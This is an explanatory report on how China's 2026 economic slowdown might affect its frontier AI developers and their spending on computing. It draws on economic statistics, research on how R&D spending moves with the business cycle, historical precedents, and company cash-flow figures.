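# How an economic slowdown in China could affect its frontier AI and its investment in computing

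## What is happening to China's economy, and what does frontier AI need from it?

China has the world's second-largest economy and, after the United States, the most important group of companies building frontier AI models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. These models cost a great deal before they earn anything, because their makers have to buy or rent specialised chips, house and power them in data centres, and pay scarce researchers. Through 2026, Chinese spending on these things rose sharply while much of the rest of the economy weakened. How long this can continue depends on the kind of economic weakness China has and on who pays for the chips.

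### The economy in late 2026

China's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces, was 5 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. Growth fell to 4.3 per cent in the second quarter, the slowest since the end of 2022, according to The Straits Times' *China's economy slows, exposing widening divide between exports and domestic demand* (2026). It recovered to 4.5 per cent in the third quarter, bringing growth for the first nine months to 4.6 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). That is just inside the government's target of 4.5 to 5 per cent for the year.

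The spread around the average is very wide. The official figures below come from two Straits Times reports, *China’s economy misses forecasts with across-the-board slowdown* (2026) and *China’s trade surplus soars past US$1 trillion as AI boom powers exports* (2026), and from Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026).

| Measure | Period | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | October 2026 | +4.8% |
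| Retail sales of goods | October 2026 | +0.4% |
| Fixed-asset investment | January–October 2026 | −8.1% |
| Property investment | January–October 2026 | −21.6% |
| Exports, in dollars | October 2026 | +35.2% |
| Consumer prices | October 2026 | +0.7% |
| Producer prices | October 2026 | +5.7% |

The dollar figure slightly overstates export growth because the yuan has gained against the dollar. *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (Global Times, 2026) puts the October rise at 28.7 per cent in yuan. Much of the rise also comes from higher prices. The value of exported chips rose 137 per cent in a year when chips became much more expensive. Even so, foreign customers are buying a lot more from China, while Chinese households are hardly buying more.

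China's economy did not pick up in November. The official purchasing managers' index for manufacturing was 49.4, according to Morningstar's *China's Economic Activity Remained Subdued in November* (2026), and a reading below 50 indicates contraction. City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026) reported that Premier Li Qiang nonetheless said on 2 December that China would meet its growth target. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, and then the Central Economic Work Conference meet each December to set economic plans for the following year. Neither had met by 4 December, when The Business Times' *China set to map out 2027 economic plans under US tech curbs* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs and many other banks expected a 2027 growth target of around 4.5 per cent and little appetite for large stimulus.

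The slowdown began with housing, where a slump has dragged on growth for more than five years. Home prices were still falling in October. Chinese families hold much of their wealth in flats, so falling prices make them feel poorer and save more. In 2026, a worsening job market and the end of subsidies for car purchases weakened spending further, according to The Business Times' *China's consumption falters, investment slump deepens despite factory rebound* (2026). Weak demand also leaves firms with thin margins and little reason to build new plants. Manufacturers' margins averaged 4.9 per cent in July, compared with as much as 6.7 per cent in 2021.

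Local governments have suffered too. They used to get part of their income from selling land to developers, and they carry heavy debts from years of building roads, railways and industrial parks, much of it through companies they own. Some now pay their suppliers late, and Citigroup's economists want Beijing to issue bonds specifically to clear what local governments owe to firms. In *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026), Logan Wright of the research firm Rhodium Group argues that the banks and the budget have become weak tools for supporting demand at home, which leaves China more dependent on exports. He calls the process "metastasizing decay". The budget held back growth for most of 2026. Government spending fell 3.5 per cent in the first nine months, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune and relayed in UA.News' *China's real GDP grew by 4.5% in the third quarter*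 (2026).

Most accounts of China's economic troubles since 2023 include falling prices, but prices are now rising. Producer prices are rising fast, led by coal and oil, and GDP measured in current prices grew 6 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest pace since early 2022, according to Yu (2026), in *China’s Third-Quarter GDP Growth Edges Up to 4.5%*. This is mostly because energy and electronics have become more expensive. Of the 0.7 per cent rise in consumer prices in October, petrol accounted for about 0.63 percentage points, and storage devices, computers, tablets and phones for another 0.26. Together these exceed the total rise, so everything else got slightly cheaper on balance. Underlying demand is as weak as before. For anyone equipping a data centre, the new inflation only raises costs, with consumer prices of data storage equipment up 45 per cent in a year.

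### How far to trust the figures

Many economists think China's economy is growing more slowly than its statistics office reports, partly because the official figures are so smooth. Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025) points out that official growth recovered from 3 per cent in 2022 to around 5 per cent in 2023 and has stayed there since, despite the worst property crash in the country's modern history.

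Rhodium estimates that China's economy grew by 2.5 to 3 per cent in 2025, against an official 5 per cent. The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, puts growth for the year about one percentage point below the official rate, and growth in the last quarter at 3.3 per cent, as Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) records. Real growth is roughly growth in current prices minus the rise in prices, so a statistics office that understates inflation overstates growth. BOFIT's model corrects only the official price index, according to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw. Rhodium's estimate is lower because it also rejects the official account of investment.

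China's official investment figures are hard to reconcile. According to Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025), fixed-asset investment, the official measure of spending on buildings, infrastructure and equipment, was 11 per cent lower in July to November 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Yet the statistics office reported that investment added 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2025, which Rhodium says "makes no sense".

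The same puzzle returned in 2026 on a larger scale. Fixed-asset investment in the first four months was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Investment in Fixed Assets from January to April 2026* (2026). The year-to-date decline reached 5.7 per cent after six months, 7.2 per cent after nine and 8.1 per cent after ten. The bureau publishes growth only for the year to date, so analysts have to infer the monthly figures. If October makes up about a tenth of the ten-month total, investment that month must have fallen by some 16 per cent. Trivium China, a consultancy, does the same calculation with finer weights and gets almost 17 per cent, the sharpest monthly fall on record by its estimate.

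GDP can grow by more than 4 per cent while fixed-asset investment falls partly because the two measures count investment differently. Fixed-asset investment measures spending on projects, including purchases of land and existing buildings, which add nothing to output. GDP counts only new capital as investment, under the name gross capital formation, and includes some things that the project figures miss, such as changes in stocks of goods. A collapse in land sales therefore reduces fixed-asset investment much more than gross capital formation. Past exaggeration may also explain part of the gap. Rhodium accepts that the project figures have overstated investment in the past, and OSW thinks that some of the recent fall may correct earlier inflated reports. If last year's total was too high, this year's actual decline is smaller than the reported one.

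Net exports supplied almost 40 per cent of growth in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.8 of the 4.5 percentage points. The remaining 2.7 points have to come from public and private consumption and from capital formation. That is conceivable, since spending on services grew 5 per cent over nine months, against 1.1 per cent for goods. But it requires that true investment has fallen little or not at all, which sceptics do not accept.

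Rhodium forecast growth of only 1 to 2.5 per cent for 2026, The Standard reported, when the International Monetary Fund expected 4.5 per cent. Rhodium made its forecast before the export surge of 2026, so it is probably too low. China is probably growing more slowly than it reports, perhaps by 1 to 2.5 percentage points if the gaps estimated for 2025 still hold. Nobody outside the statistics office can say exactly how large the gap is, and the direction of each data series is more reliable than its level.

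### Slowdown, recession and four cases

A slowdown is a fall in the growth rate of an economy, which may still be growing. A recession is a sustained fall in total output, by a common rule of thumb for two quarters in a row. Official data show that China is in a slowdown but not a recession. Financial Express' *China's economy grew 4.5% in Q3* (2026) reports that GDP was 1.2 per cent larger in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Rhodium's much more pessimistic figures for 2025 also show the economy growing.

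China's headline growth figure compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which would hide the start of a recession. Suppose that output rises 1.2 per cent in each of two quarters and then shrinks by 0.5 per cent in each of the next two. Two consecutive quarters of contraction count as a recession by the usual rule of thumb, but the headline figure would still show growth of about 1.4 per cent over the year. The quarter-on-quarter figure is therefore better for spotting a recession early.

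"A weaker Chinese economy" can mean quite different things for AI, and it helps to fix four cases.

*Long stagnation* means that growth falls to a low but positive rate and stays there for years, with weak demand and no sharp break. Japan after 1990 is the usual comparison. Free Malaysia Today's *China likely to set 4.5%-5% growth target in 2026* (2026) warns that China may come to feel as if it is in a recession while its headline growth still exceeds that of richer countries. If Rhodium is right, long stagnation has already begun.

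*Outright recession* means output falls for two quarters or more. Profits and tax receipts then fall quickly, and companies have to revise budgets they based on expected growth.

In a *financial crisis*, lenders or bond investors refuse to renew loans, and even healthy borrowers lose access to money. This could happen whether the economy is growing modestly or not at all. China has weak points. Credit growth hit record lows in the second half of 2025, according to Rhodium Group, and local governments depend on constant refinancing. But the state owns the largest banks and can tell them to keep lending, so a slow decline is more likely than a sudden stop. The state also intervenes early. In late November 2026, state funds bought shares on a large scale to halt a fall in the stock market, and the State Council, China's cabinet, discussed the market twice in ten days, according to World Journal's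 *觀察站／年前政治大事 北京召開中經會前 經濟先維穩* (2026).

A *fall in foreign demand* would hurt exports, now the strongest part of China's economy. Economists in a Bloomberg survey already expect growth in dollar exports to slow to 8 per cent in 2027, from 23 per cent so far in 2026. This scenario is worse because orders would actually fall, whether from tariffs, a world recession or the end of the global rush to build AI data centres, which has lifted Chinese electronics most.

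One case can lead to another. Lost exports would quickly lead to recession, and a recession would strain the banks. But the cases hurt different people first. Stagnation mostly weakens the finances of consumers and local governments gradually, whereas a credit crisis could stop a well-run data centre project within weeks.

### What frontier AI consumes

Frontier AI's basic input is compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built to do the enormous numbers of multiplications these models require. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend is the main Chinese alternative. Training creates or improves a model by feeding it text and other data and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the data well. Inference is running the finished model for users.

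A standard approximation gives the amount of computation needed for training and inference. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in use and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Inference takes about 2 × *N* operations per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. One chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 950 years to do this, and 10,000 of them linked together would need about 35 days. Inference has used as much computation as training once the model has processed 60 trillion tokens for users, three times the training data, and a service with hundreds of millions of users can reach that quickly. The approximation leaves out failed experiments and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in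 which the model produces many attempts and learns from the good ones, and developers now spend heavily on both.

A downturn affects the two kinds of spending differently. A company pays for training in advance, with no certainty of a return, and can postpone or shrink a run without customers noticing at first. Inference spending depends on use, so it falls if customers leave, but as long as they stay the company must keep paying or switch the service off.

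The data centres that house AI chips need land, buildings, cooling, memory, fast networks and a great deal of electricity. China is well placed to supply the electricity. It has built so much renewable capacity in recent years that Trivium's analysts see the grid's ability to carry the load as a bigger question than adding generation. Frontier AI needs relatively few researchers, but they are among the hardest inputs to replace. Chinese companies still rely heavily on Nvidia's chips to train their best models, and the United States tightened its limits on their access to advanced chips in November 2026, so a firm with enough money may still be unable to get the computing power it needs.

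### Who pays

The large technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, build and rent data centres for their own models and for their cloud customers. They fund this with money from older businesses such as online shopping, games and advertising, and to some extent by borrowing. Weak consumer spending affects those older businesses directly.

The central government provides money through research budgets and national programmes, and it steers how others spend theirs. Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026) reports that the Politburo's July 2026 meeting called for work on six major infrastructure networks and for the AI Plus Initiative, a campaign to spread AI through the economy. The Six Networks programme covers data centres, power grids, fibre and waterways. Local governments contribute land, cheap electricity, subsidies and their own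 computing centres, from budgets that the property slump has strained.

The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, own data centres and rent out computing. They are listed companies with steady income from phone and broadband bills, but they take direction from the central government. Banks lend to nearly everyone on this list. The policy banks, which are state banks that lend for government aims rather than for profit, matter most for projects that ordinary lenders would not fund.

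Start-ups such as Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, depend on investors who buy shares in the hope of later gains: venture capital firms, the technology giants, government guidance funds (state-sponsored funds that take stakes in favoured industries) and, once a company lists, stock-market investors. This funding can stop faster than any other, since investors lose little by waiting six months.

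The same yuan may pass through several of these organisations. For example, a policy bank might lend to a telecom operator, which builds a data centre and rents it to a technology company. That company then sells computing time to a start-up, which pays with an investor's money. Adding up everyone's budgets would count that yuan several times, and a failure at one organisation can stop payments among the others.

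## Do companies and governments usually cut research spending in a downturn?

Companies usually cut research spending, or raise it more slowly, when the economy weakens. Economists call such spending procyclical. The pattern surprised many of them, because a well-known argument implies that research should be countercyclical, rising in a slump. Most of the evidence is about research and development (R&D), which overlaps only partly with spending on frontier AI. Researchers' salaries and experimental training runs count as R&D, while a data centre that serves paying customers is ordinary investment.

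### Why a slump could be a good time for research

The idea that a slump should encourage research goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A company's staff can make products today or develop better ones for later. In a slump, production earns less, so the company gives up less by moving people to research. If those people are as likely as ever to discover something, research returns more relative to the income given up.

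Gadi Barlevy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, set this out as a small model. In Barlevy (2004), *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models*, an economy has *L* workers, of whom *R* do research and the rest make goods. With the stock of capital fixed at 1, output is

*Y* = *z* × [λᴹ × (*L* − *R*)]¹⁻ᵅ

Here *z* is productivity in making goods, which is high in a boom and low in a slump. *M* is the number of improvements discovered so far, and each multiplies a worker's output of components by λ, a number above 1. The exponent contains α, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the contribution of capital. New improvements arrive at the rate φ*R*, where φ is each researcher's productivity.

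Moving one more worker into research reduces output by (1 − α) × *Y* / (*L* − *R*). This loss is proportional to *z*, so if *z* drops by 5 per cent, the loss does too. Meanwhile φ stays the same, and the resulting improvement will still raise output when the boom returns. Barlevy proves that a planner who cared only about total output over time would do at least as much research in the slump as in the boom. The assumption that φ stays the same has some support, since a given research effort yields about as many patents in a recession as at other times.

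Uncertainty by itself is a weaker reason to delay research than to delay a factory. A carmaker unsure of future demand can put off a new factory and learn more by waiting, but an AI developer can find out whether a new training method works only by running the experiment.

Schumpeter's argument does not fit frontier AI well. It depends on research mainly using people who would otherwise be producing something. Barlevy defends this for ordinary R&D, where labour is the main input and about 40 per cent of wages go to support staff. He also cites a result by Philippe Aghion and Gilles Saint-Paul that research rises and falls with the economy if it uses finished goods instead of labour. Frontier AI uses enormous amounts of finished goods, above all chips. A Chinese slump may make engineers easier to hire, but it does little to lower the price of memory and processors, because demand for them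 is global.

### Why research falls anyway

The first explanation is that companies run short of money. A company pays for research now and earns from it later, if at all. In a good year it can pay out of profits, but in a recession profits fall and it has to borrow more to keep the same projects going, just when savers have less to lend and borrowing costs more. Some companies then suspend projects, and others don't start new ones. A company may even hold back before money runs short, because a project abandoned halfway is worth very little.

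Research is also poor collateral for a loan. A bank can seize a building and sell it, but nobody will pay much for an unfinished experiment. A data centre full of chips is much better collateral than a research team, so a lender might finance a data centre but not the development of a model.

Barlevy's own explanation applies even to companies with plenty of cash. Rivals learn from a company's new product and improve on it, so the inventor can count only on the early profits. For example, a discovery might earn 100 a year in normal times but 60 a year in a slump that will last two more years. If rivals take over the market after two years, the discovery earns 120 when launched in the slump and 200 when launched in a boom. If the company keeps its market for ten years, the figures are 920 and 1,000. If research also costs a fifth less in the slump, it is worth pursuing the long-lived discovery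 at once but postponing the short-lived one.

Barlevy argues that innovators tend to patent soon after discovery, although a company could in principle do the research in a slump and withhold the result until sales recover. In his basic model, the mechanism only tilts research towards booms, without making it procyclical overall. Research becomes procyclical only if profits swing more widely than the rest of the economy. They do in reality, and Barlevy builds this into the model by giving firms fixed costs.

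Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), in *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*, found that R&D spending rises and falls more with the economy in industries whose products become obsolete faster. Van Giersbergen, van Garderen and Bun (2018) have since raised doubts about the analysis, so the finding deserves only moderate weight. If it is right, R&D spending by AI developers should be among the most sensitive to the economy, because a leading model can lose its lead within months and rivals can learn a great deal from studying an open-weight model.

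But this mechanism depends on profits from the new product. In most industries, those profits closely follow the national economy, but profits from Chinese AI may follow it much less closely. If customers keep buying more AI while they buy fewer cars and flats, then by the same reasoning, AI research should increase during a slowdown.

### What companies have done

There is fairly clear evidence that private R&D in the United States usually weakens in recessions. *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?* (Barlevy, 2005) compared economic growth from 1954 to 2002 with inflation-adjusted private R&D spending and with the number of scientists and engineers companies employed to do R&D. At least one of these two measures weakened in almost every recession. The exception was the early 1980s, when R&D kept growing at its earlier pace. *On the Cyclicality of R&D* (Ouyang, 2007) also found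 that R&D tended to rise and fall with output in 20 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1998.

Barlevy then tested whether a shortage of money explains the pattern. He looked at listed companies with at least $50 million in cash, and separately at those with a net worth of at least $150 million, both in 1996 dollars. Their R&D growth fell in every recession and followed the economy more closely than that of listed companies in general. If a lack of credit were the only cause, these companies should have done more research during recessions.

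*Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) found a different pattern among 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. R&D was countercyclical in firms without credit constraints, as Schumpeter's argument predicts. The tighter the constraints, the more procyclical R&D became, and in the most constrained firms it fell sharply in recessions. Credit constraints had this effect only in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets that a lender could seize.

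Both results fit the view that credit constraints deepen research cuts in a downturn, but they conflict over whether companies without those constraints raise their research or merely cut it less. No obvious test settles this. Barlevy's measure is cruder, because a company's cash partly reflects how good a year it has had, which could make research at cash-rich companies look more procyclical than it is. The French study covers many more firms, but only eleven years in one country.

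R&D can be procyclical without falling in a downturn. Barlevy's evidence is mostly about growth rates, and a company whose R&D grows more slowly can still spend more than the year before. These studies also offer little evidence on the size of the effect for a company under strong competitive pressure. Between 1957 and 1998, firms with at least 5,000 employees did 81 per cent of the R&D that American industry both funded and performed. Many small firms may therefore cut sharply without changing the national total much. Sedgley, Burger and Tan point out that swings in R&D affect long-run growth only if they show up across the whole economy.

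These findings concern recessions that mostly lasted about a year. Diego Comin and Mark Gertler, whom Barlevy cites, studied swings of 8 to 50 years and found that R&D was strongly procyclical over those too. This may be the more worrying result for China, because a rich company can get through two bad quarters on its savings, but ten years of weak growth would lower both its expected profits and its cash.

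Some improvements do become more common in slumps, including retraining workers, reorganising, and upgrading to widely available machines, according to studies that Barlevy cites. Rivals learn little from such changes, so the firm keeps the gain. A Chinese manufacturer might therefore install existing AI tools in a downturn to save on wages, even if the company that develops the models is reducing its research.

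### Start-ups suffer most at the beginning

Start-ups have few profits and little collateral, so they depend on investors' willingness to fund them. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (2020), Howell, Lerner and colleagues matched venture capital deals with 2.68 million American patents issued from 1976 to 2017. They counted a patent as venture-backed if a company applied for it between the company's first and last funding rounds, and compared recession months with other months.

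The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30 per cent in recessions, and the money in them by 39 per cent. Late-stage deals showed no measurable decline in number. Venture-backed companies file only about 3.6 per cent of patents in the data, and in recessions that share was 5.6 per cent lower, which means a drop to roughly 3.4 per cent. The loss in quality was larger:

| Venture-backed patents compared with others | Normal times | Recessions |
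|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of being in the top 1% by citations | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| Likelihood of being in the top 1% by originality | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Likelihood of being in the top 1% by closeness to science | 2 times | 1.6 times |

Originality here means drawing on many technical fields, and closeness to science means citing many academic papers. Nearly all of the decline came from early-stage companies. Those that patented in both good and bad times did not become less inventive, so the decline most likely happened because investors chose different companies. *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), a revised version of the paper, adds that investors in start-up hubs were the most likely to switch to less innovative companies that were closer to making a profit.

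Howell and colleagues doubt that there were simply fewer good ideas to fund in recessions. The share of deals going to biotechnology, where demand depends little on the business cycle, did not rise, and the share going to consumer goods did not fall. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession did not show the same loss of quality, presumably because they could work for longer before needing more. Investors also moved towards companies they had already backed. The share of deals led by an earlier investor rose by 3.4 percentage points, about 15 per cent of its usual level.

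This last result shows how a shortage of money can spread through healthy companies. Venture funds save their cash because they expect their existing companies to need help and their own backers to give them less next time. Start-ups then struggle to raise a first round because each investor fears that nobody will fund the second. The most ambitious companies are the most exposed because they need the most rounds.

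Early-stage venture capital deals in the United States fell during the Covid recession of 2020, which was clearly not caused by a lack of technical ideas. In the four months after 4 March, these deals were 34 per cent below their level of the previous five months, while late-stage deals held up much better.

The resilience of late-stage companies in these findings offers only limited reassurance about frontier AI. The number of late-stage deals held steady, but the estimated effect on the amount of money invested in them was large and negative, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A company that needs a billion dollars can be in trouble if deals continue at half the size. American patent data are also a poor measure of innovation by model developers, who publish papers or release model weights and may patent little of their work.

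Booms also fund many failures. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, found that start-ups first funded in a hot market went bankrupt more often. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which were cited more often. A downturn therefore removes much waste but also some of the most valuable experiments, and investors cannot tell them apart in advance.

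### Governments and the credit they direct

A government can borrow when its tax receipts fall, so it has more freedom than most companies to protect research spending. But governments usually set research goals as a share of GDP, which gives them little reason to do so. Peters, Hud and colleagues note that China aimed to raise R&D to 2.5 per cent of GDP by 2020, while the European Union aimed for 3 per cent. These goals include research by companies. If a country keeps R&D at a fixed share of GDP, its R&D spending slows with the economy, and a country whose GDP shrinks can reach its goal without spending more.

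China responded to the 2008 financial crisis with economic stimulus, but research was not its main focus. The government announced 4 trillion yuan of extra spending over two years, equal to 12.6 per cent of 2008 GDP, mostly for infrastructure and social welfare. It also loosened rules for banks and lowered lending rates, and new bank loans doubled. According to VoxChina's *The Dark Side of the Chinese Fiscal Stimulus*, fixed investment accounted for nearly 90 per cent of China's growth in 2009.

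The best evidence on who got the new loans comes from Cong, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Allocation Under Economic Stimulus*. They matched confidential records from the 19 largest Chinese banks, which covered 80 per cent of bank lending to firms, with a survey of manufacturers. A firm may borrow more because its bank offers more or because its own business is improving. To isolate the bank's effect, they measured how much each firm's existing banks raised their lending to firms in other cities and other industries, which should have nothing to do with that firm's own prospects. They could do this because some banks expanded much faster than others, and 95 per cent of new loans came from banks that had lent to the firm before.

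The more a firm's banks increased their lending, the more the firm borrowed, invested and hired. A 1 per cent larger increase in credit led to a 0.3 per cent larger increase in workers. But extra bank lending raised borrowing 38 per cent more at state-owned firms than at private ones. Before 2009, new credit had tended to go to firms that used capital productively, and the stimulus reversed this. Cong and colleagues attribute about 70 per cent of the damage to the shift towards state firms and the rest to a shift towards less productive firms within the private sector. The preference for state firms persisted for some time after the stimulus ended.

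State ownership of the banks does not seem to explain why they favoured state firms, since banks with a larger state share did not expand their lending faster. Cong and colleagues favour the explanation that state firms have an implicit government guarantee, which makes banks prefer them when many borrowers might fail. They could not test this directly, but the loan records are consistent with it. Before the stimulus, loans to state firms went bad more often than loans to private firms, and during the stimulus that gap closed.

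Manufacturers took only 23 per cent of new bank loans in 2008, according to *Impacts of Monetary Stimulus on Credit Allocation and the Macroeconomy*, so these results leave out most of the lending. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2020) used loans in all sectors in *Monetary Stimulus Amidst the Infrastructure Investment Spree* and reached a similar conclusion, that infrastructure investment made looser monetary policy considerably less effective at getting credit to private firms.

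Borrowing by local governments seems to have made this worse. Yi Huang, Marco Pagano and Ugo Panizza compared Chinese cities and found that local government debt displaced investment by private firms, as Cong and colleagues report. If a city's banks can lend only a limited amount, loans to city-owned companies for building roads leave less for private manufacturers. None of these studies measured research, but private firms that cannot borrow to buy machines are probably no more able to borrow for research.

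In another stimulus of this kind, the state telecom operators would get loans well before a private AI laboratory, unless lenders thought that Beijing would not let the laboratory fail. That exception may matter, because Cong and colleagues cite evidence that local governments in 2009 also steered money to private firms they favoured, and AI companies are now in favour. Computing is also now part of the infrastructure programme, which it was not in 2009. But the money would still probably benefit the owners of data centres, who are not necessarily good at using them.

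Any benefit to research from the end of the property boom would probably come slowly, and more through people's career choices and investors' attention than through bank loans. Some people hope for a benefit because developers no longer absorb so much credit and companies have less reason to speculate in land instead of doing research, but this is conjecture. The loan records give some reason for caution. If 95 per cent of new loans come from a firm's existing banks, a bank that has lost its property clients will not quickly start lending to software companies. Cheaper land also reduces the value of the collateral held by companies that own it.

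### The United States after 2000

The American telecom and internet bust is the obvious precedent for a collapse in technology spending. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic that had not yet arrived, and investors bought into almost anything connected with the internet. Technology shares began to fall in March 2000, and the Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. The recession in the wider economy was mild, lasting only from March to November 2001.

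Barlevy describes the drop in R&D spending during the 2001 recession as dramatic, although growth in research employment had begun to slow several years earlier. Companies that had done nothing wrong also suffered. Howell and colleagues cite work by one of their co-authors, Richard Townsend, showing that venture funds with heavy exposure to information technology became more likely to abandon their companies in other fields, such as biotechnology.

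Investors lost their money when companies such as WorldCom went bankrupt, but most of the cables they had paid for stayed in use under new owners. The spare capacity made bandwidth cheap for the internet companies that grew up afterwards.

China has also built computing capacity ahead of demand, and that capacity might likewise be useful after a downturn, but for much less time. Fibre laid in 1999 was still useful twenty years later, whereas an AI chip can become uneconomic within several years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Old chips would keep their value longer in China than elsewhere, because buyers there cannot freely get the newest ones. A more basic difference is that the American bust began in technology and then hurt the economy, while China's weakness began in housing. The American case is therefore a better guide to what would happen if the global AI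 boom ended than to what a deeper housing slump would do.

### Japan after 1990

Japan in the 1990s looks more like China today. Share prices collapsed in 1990, land prices followed, and banks spent years supporting borrowers who could not repay. Around 1990, Japanese companies led in memory chips and made about half of the world's semiconductors, but thirty years later they made about a tenth.

Japan's total research spending dipped in the early 1990s and then recovered, and it remained very high as a share of GDP by international standards. With state backing, NEC could still build the Earth Simulator, which was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2002 to 2004. Japanese suppliers of chipmaking materials and equipment also stayed strong.

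Japan lost the ability to keep up in memory chips, where each generation of product requires a new and more expensive factory. South Korean memory makers, led by Samsung, kept building through bad years, and the Japanese conglomerates found it harder to match them. NEC and Hitachi combined their memory businesses in 1999 into what became Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012. This is a worrying precedent for frontier AI, because a developer that skips one generation of chips or one large training run can fall behind even while its total research budget looks healthy.

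It is hard to say how much of this the slump caused. The 1986 semiconductor agreement with the United States, a strong yen and the shift to cheap memory for personal computers all hurt Japanese chipmakers, and some of these pressures began before the crash. Like Japan then, China has a property slump, burdened banks and pressure from the United States. But Japan was defending a lead in an established industry, while China is trying, with strong political support, to catch up in a young one. Japanese chipmakers could also buy any equipment they could afford, but had to compete for customers on an open world market. Chinese AI companies cannot buy the best chips, but they face little competition at home from the leading American developers, who do not offer their models in China.

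## Can China's technology companies keep building data centres while consumers spend less?

China's large technology companies used to pay for their servers out of earnings and have money left over. That stopped being true of Alibaba in 2025 and of Tencent in 2026. Both were still making large profits, but they were spending far more on computing. They now depend on savings, lenders and shareholders as well as customers, so a weaker economy could affect their AI budgets in more than one way.

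### How a lost sale reaches a data centre

Alibaba's shopping sites charge merchants for advertising and take a commission on sales. Tencent sells games and advertising, much of it inside its messaging app WeChat. ByteDance earns most of its money from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Baidu built its business on search advertising. When households buy less, merchants immediately pay less in commission and often cut their advertising budgets later. The platforms still have to pay their engineers and run their servers, so the cash they generate falls by a larger percentage than their revenue.

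What remains after investment follows from an identity:

*free cash flow* = *operating cash flow* − *capital expenditure (capex)*

Operating cash flow is what a company receives from customers minus what it pays suppliers, staff and the tax office. Capex is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers. Alibaba (2026) reported operating cash flow of 22.9 billion yuan for the quarter to June 2026. Its capex was 67.8 billion yuan, according to 饶 (2026), so its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was about −45 billion yuan. Weak consumption lowers operating cash flow. AI raises capex and also lowers operating cash flow, because researchers' pay, rented computing and free chatbots are running costs.

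Alibaba's accounts show weak consumer spending most clearly. Its income from merchants' advertising and commissions fell 5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. Without a new business development programme, it would have grown 1 per cent. A year earlier, Alibaba (2025) had reported 10 per cent growth.

Baidu's online advertising revenue fell 22 per cent over the same year, from 15.3 to 11.9 billion yuan, only partly because of the economy. Baidu (2026) attributes the 15 per cent fall in its newer AI-based advertising partly to "a challenging macroeconomic environment", but also to competition and its own decision to put users' experience ahead of income while it rebuilds its search engine around AI.

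Yet Tencent's advertising revenue grew 19 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The company credits AI with improving its ad targeting, and also reports higher spending by sellers of consumer goods and local services. Businesses short of customers may well advertise more for a time, and they move their budgets to wherever advertising works best. A consumer slump therefore hurts some platforms much more than others.

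Price wars have probably cost Alibaba more than weak consumer spending has. The company spent heavily to win customers in quick commerce (delivery within about an hour) while rivals competed for households whose total spending was growing little. Alibaba (2026) reported that operating cash flow fell 53 per cent, to 76.2 billion yuan, in the year to March 2026, and named quick commerce and cloud infrastructure as the main reasons for its negative free cash flow.

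Those losses have since shrunk. In the third quarter, the adjusted profit of Alibaba's e-commerce division more than tripled from a year earlier to 38.9 billion yuan, a gain of about 27.5 billion, or more than half of the quarter's capex. A few extra percentage points of growth in shopping could not have raised profit as much, but Alibaba cannot repeat this gain once the losses are gone.

### What the accounts show

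Figures in the table are in billions of yuan for the third quarter of 2026 unless otherwise stated. Alibaba's capex and free cash flow come from The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*, and its operating cash flow is approximately the sum of the two. Tencent's cash flows come from 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026), and Baidu's reserves come from 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). ByteDance is private, so its figures come from press reports instead of company accounts.

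| Company | Revenue, change on a year earlier | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Reserves or debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 271.5 (+10%) | about 16 | 50.5 | −34.5 | 474.5 in cash and liquid investments (June) |
| Tencent | 207.3 (+8%) | 2.6 | 81.4 | −69.1 | net debt of 13.7 |
| Baidu | 30.8 (−1%) | 2.8 | – | – | 276.6 in cash and investments |
| ByteDance | about +30% (first half) | – | 200 to 500 (reported plans for 2026) | – | new bank loan of about US$30 billion |

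Tencent increased its capex most abruptly. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported capex of 13 billion yuan and free cash flow of 58.5 billion (Tencent, 2025). A year later, its capex for one quarter exceeded the 79.2 billion it had spent in all of 2025. Analysts had expected 55.4 billion for that quarter, according to 世界新聞網's *AI建設大增 騰訊自由現金流擴至負691億人民幣*.

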